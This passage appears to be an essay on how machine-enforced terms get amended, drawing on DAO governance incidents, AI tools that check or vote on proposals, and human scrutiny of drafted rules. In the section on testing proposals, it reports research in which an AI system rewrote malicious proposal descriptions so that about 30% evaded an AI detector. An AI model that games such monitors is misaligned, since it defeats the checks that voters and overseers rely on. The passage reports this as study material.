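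The NAFTA governments also shared an interest in a narrower promise, because investors could sue any of them. But a looser interpretation of a computing cap may help one rival and harm the other. If the successor's 15 extra permits go mostly to one state, that state has a strong reason to refuse to sign a correction. The new interpretation becomes the status quo, and the state can preserve it with a veto that was meant to protect both governments from unwanted changes.

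The treaty could reverse this by keeping the old version's decisions in force until both governments accept the new version's. Then the state that wants the new interpretation needs the other's consent, as it would for an amendment. But either state could delay a better model, and the old version may have no decision for a new kind of site. A more cautious rule would permit only what both versions permit. In the example with 35 changes, that leaves 30 permitted sites, fewer than either version would allow, so a rule meant for the largest training centres would restrict weather services.

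An AI enforcer also has advantages over a human tribunal here. Before signing a statement, the governments could give it to a copy of the enforcer, rerun the 100 cases and see which decisions changed. NAFTA's ministers couldn't test their note this way, and learned over the next decade how different arbitrators interpreted it. Once the governments signed the statement, the enforcer could apply it to every site within hours. They could also write the statement as a list of decided cases, such as "the firm that warns ships is public and the hedge fund is not", which leaves less to interpret than another general phrase.

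The treaty would have to make the parties' joint statements about its meaning binding on the enforcer, as NAFTA did for its tribunals. Under the default rule, a system trained on international law might reasonably treat a joint statement as one factor to weigh, or decide that it was an amendment and ignore it. Human arbitrators in *Pope & Talbot* came close to ignoring one for that reason.

None of this helps if nobody notices the change, but checking for one takes little time. At five minutes a case, one official could compare two versions' decisions on 100 cases in a little over a working day. She wouldn't need to understand how either model works to see that the firm that warns ships had a permit on Monday and lost it on Tuesday. The comparison wouldn't show her which version is right, however, and if the two governments never agreed on what "public" meant, neither version has an earlier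 agreement to follow. The governments would have to negotiate a meaning, and their statement of it would in effect be an amendment.

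## What happened when blockchain organisations voted on code

An amendment can also go wrong because the people who voted for it misunderstood what it would do. Members of blockchain organisations, known as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), regularly vote on changes to the code that enforces their terms. This makes DAOs the closest working example of a right to revise machine-enforced terms. Many run lending services or exchanges, and *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that DAOs together hold more than $30 billion.

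### From proposal to running code

Members hold tokens, which anyone can buy, and each token usually carries one vote. Many members delegate their votes to someone who follows the proposals for them. A proposal consists of the code that will run if it passes and a description in ordinary language. Members mostly read the description, which does not affect what the code does.

Compound, a lending service, has a typical procedure. A member needs the backing of 25,000 of Compound's tokens, called COMP, to put a proposal to a vote. According to Compound's documentation, members have two days to review the proposal and three days to vote. It passes if a majority supports it and at least 400,000 votes are in favour. The approved change then waits two more days in a timelock, a program that delays changes so that people can inspect them again. Even an urgent repair therefore takes at least a week.

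### Compound's overpayments

In 2021 Compound split its COMP rewards equally between lenders and borrowers. In some markets the rewards were high enough that people were in effect paid to borrow, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*. Proposal 62 let members set the split separately for each market. A member wrote the code and several others reviewed it, founder Robert Leshner said in Stockhead's *‘Incredibly subtle’ Compound Finance coding flaw lets borrowers claim up to US$84m*. The proposal passed with 729,781 votes in favour and none against.

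The code took effect on 29 September and began to overpay some users. NewsBTC reported that Kurt Barry, a specialist in blockchain code, had traced the fault to two places where the programmer had written ">" instead of ">=". Leshner said that nobody could stop the payments and that any repair would take seven days. According to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021), he expected at most 280,000 tokens to be paid out by mistake, because the faulty contract held only that many. Most of the reward tokens were in a separate reservoir.

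Within hours, a member submitted Proposal 63 to pause the rewards. About 87% of the votes supported it, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software. Proposal 64 repaired the fault without breaking that software and passed by 1,037,107 votes to none. It took effect on 8 October according to Compound, or 9 October according to Blockworks.

Published loss figures differ widely because some sources count the tokens at risk and others count the tokens people claimed. The table uses figures from Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), at about $300 per token.

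| What happened to the tokens by 14 October | Tokens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users wrongly claimed them and returned them | 163,000 | $49 million |
| Nobody claimed them | 130,000 | $39 million |
| Users wrongly claimed them and kept them | about 200,000 | $60 million |
| Total at risk | about 493,000 | $148 million |

The total is about 213,000 tokens above Leshner's first estimate, so more tokens must have reached the faulty contract during the wait, most likely from the reservoir. Blockworks' headline figure of over $100 million fits the 363,000 tokens that users claimed. David Rosenthal's figure of $162 million, on DSHR's Blog, fits all 493,000 tokens at about $330 each. Morris (2021) wrote *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* on 1 October, while the payments were still going on.

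Compound recovered 163,000 tokens, mostly by asking users for them. Leshner told users they could keep 10% if they returned the rest, and threatened to report the others to the US tax authorities, a message he later called "bone-headed". A further proposal would record what each user still owed, but included no way to collect it from people who had already taken the tokens.

Members voted unanimously for both the faulty change and its repair, so an observer could not have identified the faulty one from the vote counts alone.

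### The takeover of Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. On 20 May 2023 its members approved a proposal whose author claimed it matched one they had passed before. The new proposal contained an extra function, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023). After the vote, the author used this function to replace the approved code and gain 1.2 million votes. Legitimate members had only about 700,000, so the attacker could win any later vote.

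The attacker took 483,000 tokens from the members. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reported that most of them sold for 485 ether, worth $890,000, and that the remaining 39,000 were worth $160,000, for a total of $1.05 million. Fortune reported 572 ether, which is worth about the same total at that price, so the two may have counted at different times. Almost all of the money users had put into the service was out of the attacker's reach, because no vote could change the code that held it.

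Members regained control only because the attacker offered it. The attacker's proposal to restore the old arrangements passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. With 1.2 million votes, the attacker could have blocked any such proposal from the members. Members also had to decide whether the attacker's description of the proposal was true this time.

### Time to check and time to repair

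The timelock that delayed Compound's repair was meant to stop people from rushing malicious code through. Feichtinger and colleagues note that in DAOs generally, long delays make attacks less attractive, but slow decisions can also be dangerous.

An example shows how the length of the wait affects different faults. Suppose reviewers have a 10% chance each day of finding a fault, and every change, including a repair, must wait the same length of time before it takes effect. A leak does 1 unit of harm a day until the repair takes effect, and a theft does 20 units at once.

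| Wait | Chance that reviewers miss the fault | Expected harm from a leak | Expected harm from a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 0.9 | 18 |
| 7 days | 48% | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| 14 days | 23% | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 30 days | 4% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Every extra day of waiting reduces the expected harm from theft. But for a leak, waiting one or two weeks is worse than waiting a day, because the delay in repairing it does more harm than the extra review prevents. The figures are invented and assume that reviewers would eventually find every fault. Several people had already reviewed Proposal 62 without finding its fault, so another week of review might only have prolonged the leak.

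The Tornado Cash attacker replaced the code after members approved it, so more time to read would not have saved the organisation either. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) examined about 120,000 cases to see whether proposal code could change. In 140 of them, programmers had used a technique that can allow someone to put different code in the same place later. In 1,172 others, nobody had published the source code, so members could hardly have checked it.

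Parties could ease the conflict by setting a long wait for new terms and a short one for returning to terms they had already accepted. A Compound member suggested a rollback like this after the overpayments. In the computing-cap treaty, a new formula for detecting AI training might wait 90 days, while restoring last month's formula might take three days. The governments would need to test the rollback too, since Proposal 63 would have broken software just by pausing the rewards. A short wait also helps whoever controls the vote, including an attacker.

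### Testing a proposal before the vote

Reviewers can run a proposal on a copy of the blockchain to see what it does. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this on 10,190 proposals that 358 DAOs had already carried out. Their software copied the blockchain as it stood just after each proposal was submitted, cast votes from real members' accounts, moved the clock forward and ran the code. It produced a result for 89.3% of the proposals. Tally, a popular voting website, may also show a preview, but the proposer supplies it.

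A language model then compared each result with the description. For each action the code took, it had to quote a passage that justified the action. For risky actions such as transfers, the passage had to include an amount, an address or a named operation. Experts had labelled 3,864 proposals by hand and found that 893 did something their descriptions did not explain. The system caught 98.3% of these, missing about 15, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct, with about 200 false alarms.

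On a set of 144 proposals, Cai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, caught 35% of the mismatches when asked directly whether a proposal hid anything, and 86% when it had to justify each action. A member who pastes a proposal into a chatbot and asks whether it looks safe is using the weaker method.

Among all executed proposals, Cai and colleagues confirmed 69 malicious mismatches and 475 careless ones. One proposal that moved 90 ether passed with the single letter "a" as its description. Careless descriptions also help attackers, because members get used to approving code that nobody has explained.

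Attackers can adapt to the detector. When an AI system that knew the detector's exact instructions rewrote malicious descriptions, about 30% of its attempts got past the detector and would still have misled a simulated voter. Cai and colleagues recommend using the detector to choose which proposals people should examine, but advise against letting it accept or reject proposals on its own.

This test would probably have missed both Compound's fault and the attack on Tornado Cash. Proposal 62 had an honest description, and the overpayments began only when users claimed their rewards after the change. The Tornado Cash code changed after the vote. To catch such problems, testers would have to simulate what happens after an amendment takes effect and check that the code they tested is the code that will run.

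Outside audits could help with the first of these tasks. In 2023 Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune that auditing every proposal was necessary but slow and expensive, and that DAOs did not yet do it routinely. Feichtinger and colleagues also write that auditors concentrate on faulty code. Of the 28 incidents they studied, 9 involved exploiting such faults, while 14 involved someone with enough tokens to influence the vote.

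A voting website can also record the opposite of what members chose. For almost four months in 2021, Tally recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour. There is no evidence that this changed a result, but nobody noticed for months because the site did not show the recorded vote in a form that members could easily read.

### Emergency powers held by a few

Some DAOs let a small group, often called guardians, cancel a proposal or halt the system. Someone with that power might have stopped Compound's overpayments on the first day. But guardians can also cancel any proposal they dislike, so members can pass only what the guardians will tolerate. Guardians also need a safe way to use their power, as would anyone with the right to pause a treaty.

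An attacker can exploit an emergency procedure for changing code. Beanstalk, a DAO that issued its own currency, let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect immediately. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction, used it to get that majority, and approved a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine but took the DAO's money. The attack caused about $182 million in damage.

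Boardroom described how Compound's seven-day minimum caused trouble again after a failed upgrade to its price data. A proposal listed by Goverland would let a council of five expert organisations change market settings much faster. If three of the five agreed on a change, members would have three days to veto it with 400,000 votes. If they didn't, the change would go ahead a day later.

The veto would be hard to use. As of March 2024, turnout in Compound's recent votes averaged 5.12% of all COMP tokens, or about 512,000 of 10 million. At that turnout, 78% of the votes cast would have to be vetoes. Members would keep formal authority over the settings, but the council would almost always decide them.

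People who hold the keys can also ignore a vote. In 2022 members of the Aragon DAO voted to bring its treasury, later worth about $174 million, under their own control. Rosenthal reports that in May 2023 the association holding the money announced it would not complete the transfer, saying it was responding to a coordinated attack on the DAO.

### AI systems that summarise and vote

AI can take over much of the work a vote requires. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes language models that summarise proposals and recommend votes to different kinds of member. On the UOMI Network, AI agents cast token holders' votes under rules set in advance. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes AgentDAO, which turns a request in ordinary language into code for a proposal. One member could use AI to write a proposal, and the rest could use it to read the proposal and vote.

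A summary may also repeat the proposer's attempt to influence the vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used language models to look for wording that suggested how to vote. ChatGPT found such wording in about 47% of proposals and Llama 3.3 in about 27%. Because the two models' results differed so much, such models may also be unreliable at removing this influence from a summary.

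In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and could read the proposal, the members' discussion, similar past votes and the count so far. It chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Its early decisions, made without the discussion or the count, still matched the result 91.7% of the time.

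Most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option got 94% of the voting power on average. In the 156 contested votes, where the winner had at most 60%, the AI matched the result only 54.2% of the time. Among two-option votes, it matched 99% of those on proposals that called for a change, but only 64% of the rest. An AI voter that nearly always backs a proposed change would look very reliable in organisations that pass almost everything.

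Agreement with the members is also a poor measure of whether a vote was wise. An AI system that supported Proposal 62 would count as correct because every vote cast had been for it. Capponi and colleagues found that the DAO's token price rose after about half of the decisions the AI endorsed, much as it did after the decisions members made. They took this as a sign that the AI's choices made economic sense, but price movements over a few days are weak evidence, and approving proposals at random might have done about as well.

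The votes were simulated, so no one's money depended on them. If many members delegated to the same model, one misleading description could win all their votes. Members who currently disagree might also stop disagreeing, and a close vote is often the only sign that a proposal needs more thought.

### What carries over to a treaty

DAO members rarely vote, which limits what their mistakes can show about governments. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research that found 1–2% of eligible members took part in the most recent votes, and other studies that found an average turnout of 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary companies. Feichtinger and colleagues counted tokens instead of people and found that, on average, about 5% of all tokens were used to vote in the DAOs they examined.

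Attackers take advantage of low voter participation. In 2023, someone submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to Synthetify, an inactive DAO, over two months. Nobody else voted on them. The attacker then submitted another proposal with hidden code that took the DAO's funds, and it passed without opposition. By contrast, two governments that had signed a computing treaty would have staff to read each amendment, and both governments would have to approve it.

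Wealth matters much more in blockchain organisations' votes than in a treaty between two states with equal vetoes. In the votes studied in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), the largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found that the three largest voters could often decide the outcome at Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap, four of the best-known DAOs. Votes, unlike a government's veto, are also for sale on the open market, so an outsider can buy them, as the Tornado Cash attacker did to make their proposal.

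The Compound case is a better guide to treaties than the attack on Tornado Cash. Interested and competent people wrote and reviewed Compound's Proposal 62 in good faith and still missed two characters, so apathy and bought votes don't explain the mistake. Officials and their advisers could make the same kind of mistake in a formula that governs 40,000 thresholds.

DAOs have an easier task than treaty parties would in one respect: their code mostly stays the same until the next vote, so a tester can run the exact terms that will apply. The computing-cap enforcer would keep updating its thresholds while an amendment was pending, so a simulation run in the first week could be wrong by the last. The governments would have to repeat the simulation until the day the amendment took effect, and someone would need the power to postpone the amendment if the results changed.

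## Do people with the final say use it when others draft the rules?

A power to postpone or reject an amendment protects nobody if the people who hold it never use it. Parliaments and bond markets have spent decades approving text that somebody else wrote, much of it too long or obscure for the people approving it to follow. Their records can show how people treated such text before AI began to draft it. A few governments and companies have begun to use AI drafts, but they have published very little about what people did with them.

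### The British power to reject ministers' rules

Most general public law in the UK is delegated legislation, which ministers make under powers given by an Act of Parliament, usually as statutory instruments. Blackwell, a researcher at the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, wrote in *Delegated Legislation* (about 2015) that ministers made over 3,000 of these instruments a year and Parliament scrutinised about 1,200 of them. Under the most common procedure, an instrument becomes law when the minister signs it and stays in force unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days. More important instruments need a vote of approval.

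The UK Parliament very rarely rejects statutory instruments. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said in 2016 that the two Houses had rejected 17 of the 170,000 made since 1950 (Mitchell, *The dangers of delegated legislation*). The Commons has rejected only six of the instruments that become law on signature since 1946, most recently in 1979 (Fox and Fowler, 2021, *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*).

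Even the 1979 rejection was partly an accident. A new Conservative government had made an order ending price controls on paraffin, which many poor households burned for heat, and Labour MPs moved to annul it. Hansard (1979), the official record of debates, describes a shouted vote in the last two minutes. The Deputy Speaker declared the motion carried. Government MPs insisted that they had shouted "No", but he ruled that he had heard them only after announcing the result, and he refused to hold a count, which the government would probably have won. The annulment took effect a week later. The energy secretary made a new order ending the controls the same day, according to a written answer in Hansard, so paraffin buyers never got the controlled price back.

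The Hansard Society blames the lack of rejections more on the procedure than on MPs. With few exceptions, Parliament can't amend an instrument, so an MP who objects to one paragraph has to reject the whole text. Romer and Rosenthal's proposer gets its power from the same take-it-or-leave-it choice. A UK parliamentary committee report gives the same reason for the lack of rejections.

The government also controls the Commons timetable. In the 2019–21 session, ministers laid over 800 signed-first instruments before Parliament. MPs tabled motions against 13, and the Commons debated eight, five of them after the 40 days had run out. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) describes two later instruments that went undebated, one on trade with Northern Ireland and the other on a Scottish gender recognition bill. An observer counting rejections would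 record such instruments as approved, even though MPs who never get a debate have not consented to them.

Complexity and boredom matter too. Blackwell reported that the system had 16 variations on its three procedures and that most MPs did not understand it. The Labour MP Angela Eagle said, "It's pretty bloody boring to sit on a statutory instrument committee" (Hansard Society, 2021). But the House of Lords receives most of the same instruments and gives them more attention. Between November 2023 and May 2024, its main chamber debated 37 of them, while the Commons chamber debated 6 (England, 2024, *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*). The government does not control the Lords' timetable, and peers tend to be more interested in detail. The same text can therefore get very different scrutiny depending on whether its reviewers have the time and a reason to read it.

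### Checks that leave no trace in the votes

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, a committee of both Houses advised by its own lawyers, closely checks whether each of these instruments is lawful, clear and properly drafted, but it does not judge the policy. According to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (2026), the committee drew Parliament's attention to 138 of the 1,324 instruments it examined in the 2024–26 session. The reasons included defective drafting (49 instruments), a failure to follow proper legislative practice (52) and doubts about whether the minister had the legal power (21). In some other cases the committee only wanted an explanation.

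Three ways of measuring scrutiny in the same system give very different results.

| What people counted | Period | Share of instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections by either House | 1950 to 2016 | 0.01% |
| Instruments that ministers withdrew | November 2023 to May 2024 | 1.5% (7 of 459) |
| Instruments that the technical committee reported | 2024–26 session | 10% (138 of 1,324) |

The figures cover different periods, and a drafting fault is usually a reason to repair an instrument rather than reject it. Ministers replaced six of the seven instruments they withdrew. Even so, the 10% figure makes it very unlikely that the reason Parliament approves nearly every instrument is that nearly all of them are in good order.

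Some corrections are also made before anyone can count them. Only one of the 138 instruments was a draft that needed Parliament's approval before it could become law. Departments routinely send such drafts to the committee's lawyers in advance and can correct them before Parliament sees them. Similarly, if government officials sent an AI adviser's drafts back several times before approving one, the final approval could look like a formality even though the officials had changed the text.

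The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) would make more of this influence visible. MPs could approve an instrument on condition that the minister made specified changes, and a joint committee would choose which instruments deserved close study. According to an article on PoliticsHome, the reform would not let MPs rewrite the text themselves because direct amendment could undermine the reason for delegating the work and send drafts back and forth between the two Houses.

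Conditional approval would suit the computing-cap treaty, because ministers often know which effect they want to avoid but not how to draft terms that prevent it. They could approve the weather allowance provided that no university laboratory lost more than 5% of its computing, and leave the adviser to draft the terms. They would still need someone to confirm that the new draft met the condition.

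### A clause that lawyers copied without understanding it

Lawyers who write government bond contracts can reword a clause in the next contract without waiting for time in parliament, but they kept copying one that few of them could explain.

The pari passu ("on equal footing") clause provides that a debtor's creditors rank equally. In 2000 a Belgian court interpreted it in an unexpected way, letting a hedge fund that had refused reduced payments on Peruvian debt block Peru's payments to other creditors unless the fund got a share. Peru paid the fund.

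In theory, lawyers should respond to such a ruling by rewriting the clause to protect their clients, according to the abstract of the 2013 book *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*. But in the book's later online summary, Gulati and Scott (2024) report that the vast majority of contracts issued after the ruling made almost no attempt to clarify the clause.

Gulati and Scott drew on more than 200 interviews for the book. According to a review in Jotwell, most of the lawyers who drafted these contracts could not explain coherently and consistently where the clause came from or what it meant. Adams (2014) adds in *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* that no evidence from when the clause was introduced shows what it was for. Lawyers instead told stories about its origin, which Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati treat as myths in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*.

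The first chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, opens with a lawyer describing his firm's drafting software. A junior lawyer entered the type of borrower and the side the firm represented, and the program produced a standard contract in three and a half minutes, which gave the book its title. The lawyer describing the software said that "[n]o one pays that much attention to the minute details like this" because a firm that did would lose business.

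These lawyers could understand the clause, so lack of ability can't explain why they left it alone. A firm that rewrote it would have paid for the work, and rivals could have copied the result for free. New wording might also have suggested that the firm's older contracts meant what the Belgian court had said.

The clause changed after a much larger loss. From 2012, American courts used it to stop Argentina from paying most of its bondholders unless it also paid the hedge funds that had rejected its settlement, and Argentina defaulted in 2014. That August the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a standard clause that ruled out this reading. Most new international government bonds soon adopted it, but older bonds kept the old wording. The fix came about 14 years after the Belgian ruling, once the danger was obvious and a central body had offered text that everyone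 could copy.

Nobody seems to have counted how many borrowers or senior lawyers questioned the clause before signing. The unchanged contracts show only that few of them got it reworded. In the computing-cap treaty, both governments might similarly keep an obscure formula because each expects the other to pay for studying it. They could avoid this by funding a joint office to propose fixes.

### American rules drafted with Gemini

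In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini drafting a regulation. One employee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. ProPublica reported on the plan to draft rules this way in January 2026, using records and interviews with six employees. According to notes of a January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, since Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write one.

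Some employees were alarmed because the department's rules keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding. One understood the presenter to mean that staff would be left to proofread what the machine produced. In the demonstration, Gemini wrote what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but an employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would enter the federal code. An expert would notice that omission at once, but a plausible safety limit with the wrong number would be much harder to catch.

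Faster drafting also means each draft gets less attention unless the department adds reviewers. If a team can properly study 5 drafts a month and receives 50, it must either leave 45 waiting or give each one a tenth of the usual attention. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

Some researchers who spoke to ProPublica thought AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant, but warned that officials who left too much to it could break the legal requirement to base rules on reasoned decisions. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, criticised outsourcing work that legal and policy experts usually do. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported that by July concern was growing that AI could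 make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. If a company challenges a pipeline limit and the only official who handled it can't say why the draft set it at that level, the agency could lose the case or invent a reason afterwards, the danger on which Caputo and Broughel disagreed.

This legal risk gives American officials a reason to read drafts carefully, one that officials under a treaty might lack. Whether the American officials do so is unknown. The department had used AI for one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported. No public count shows how many AI drafts its staff have rejected or substantially changed. The 80% to 90% figure was a presenter's forecast of how much work Gemini could do, so it doesn't show how much of its text survives review.

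### Amendments proposed by AI in the Emirates

A plan in the United Arab Emirates comes closer to AI-advised revision. In April 2025 the country's cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to use AI to link laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and regularly suggest amendments. The AI would also help decide which laws need changing, whereas at the Department of Transportation officials choose the subject and ask for a draft.

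At the launch, the government forecast that the system could make lawmaking up to 70% faster, but no documented results appear to have followed. The effect on human control would depend on which stages were shortened. Suppose a law takes ten months and AI saves seven. If drafting used to take seven months, officials could keep all their time for consultation and review. If drafting took only three, the other four months would have to be cut from consultation and review.

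There is no public count of the amendments the system has suggested, or of how many of them officials adopted, altered or refused. Without one, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials sort through the office's suggestions or routinely sign them.

### Claude's part in its own constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, and it uses the document to train them. Kolt counts constitutions among the legal texts that AI agents can already write. Anthropic lists several Claude models as contributors to this one, though the main author was an employee, Amanda Askell. Anthropic decided what to publish and can revise the text, and Claude has no vote.

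Anthropic has not published which passages came from Claude or which suggestions its staff rejected. Even if it did, a high acceptance rate would not show that staff had deferred to Claude. Anthropic had trained earlier Claude models on its own principles, so those models would tend to suggest things that staff already agreed with. A government that trained an adviser on its own past decisions would have the same difficulty interpreting how often it accepted the adviser's suggestions.

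### What a 99% approval rate leaves open

Approval records can look the same whether the drafts were good or officials approved them without paying attention. In this invented example, officials receive 1,000 drafts in each case and never reject a good one.

| | Harmful first drafts | Repaired before the vote | Rejected | Approval rate | Harmful drafts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafter, careful officials | 10 | 0 | 9 | 99.1% | 1 |
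| Poor drafter, inattentive officials | 100 | 0 | 9 | 99.1% | 91 |
| Poor drafter, officials who intervene early | 100 | 90 | 9 | 99.1% | 1 |

The inattentive officials had the same approval rate as the others, and they let through 91 harmful drafts. In Aghion and Tirole's model, approving nearly everything can even be sensible for a government that can't follow the drafts.

Testers can separate the first two cases by planting faults, as they could to compare two advisers. Airports already test their security staff like this, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose testers slip 100 faulty drafts among the real ones and withdraw any that pass before they take effect. The number of harmful drafts among the real ones is then roughly

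harmful drafts submitted = harmful drafts rejected ÷ share of planted faults caught.

If officials catch 90 of the 100 planted faults, their 9 rejections of real drafts imply that about 10 real drafts were harmful and 1 got through. If they catch only 9 of the planted faults, the same 9 rejections imply about 100 harmful drafts, of which 91 got through. The estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones.

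Planted faults would not reveal the early repairs in the last row. To find them, the government would have to keep every version of a draft and record who asked for each change and what it did. Counting edits would mislead, since 200 corrected commas matter less than one changed threshold. In the United States, the White House office that reviews draft regulations already records whether each one changed during review, so agencies could start by marking which drafts AI wrote.

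Researchers could also test whether officials simply follow the draft by giving two groups opposite changes to judge. Suppose the treaty allows weather services 20 units of computing. One group receives a well-argued draft that raises the allowance to 30, and the other, with the same instructions, receives an equally well-argued draft that lowers it to 10. If a government has a preferred allowance and likes others less the further they are from it, it can't prefer both 30 and 10 to 20. So if most officials in each group approve their draft, they are following the draft rather than their government's preference.

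Outside specialists can re-examine a sample of approved texts, much as the British technical committee does. That committee reported 8 of the Ministry of Defence's 22 instruments and 4 of the Treasury's 140, a difference that would not appear if it approved everything. Review times are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. An official who approves a 300-page amendment in ten minutes can't have read it, but one who takes a week may have spent that time on other work.

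There are no published results from tests like these for any of the AI cases. Officials who approve 99% of drafts on time look efficient, and their superiors may not want to learn that these officials miss most of the faults. In the computing-cap treaty, though, either government could test its own officials without consent from its rival or the adviser's supplier. Testing might also improve the reviews, since officials who know that some drafts contain planted faults have a reason to look for them.
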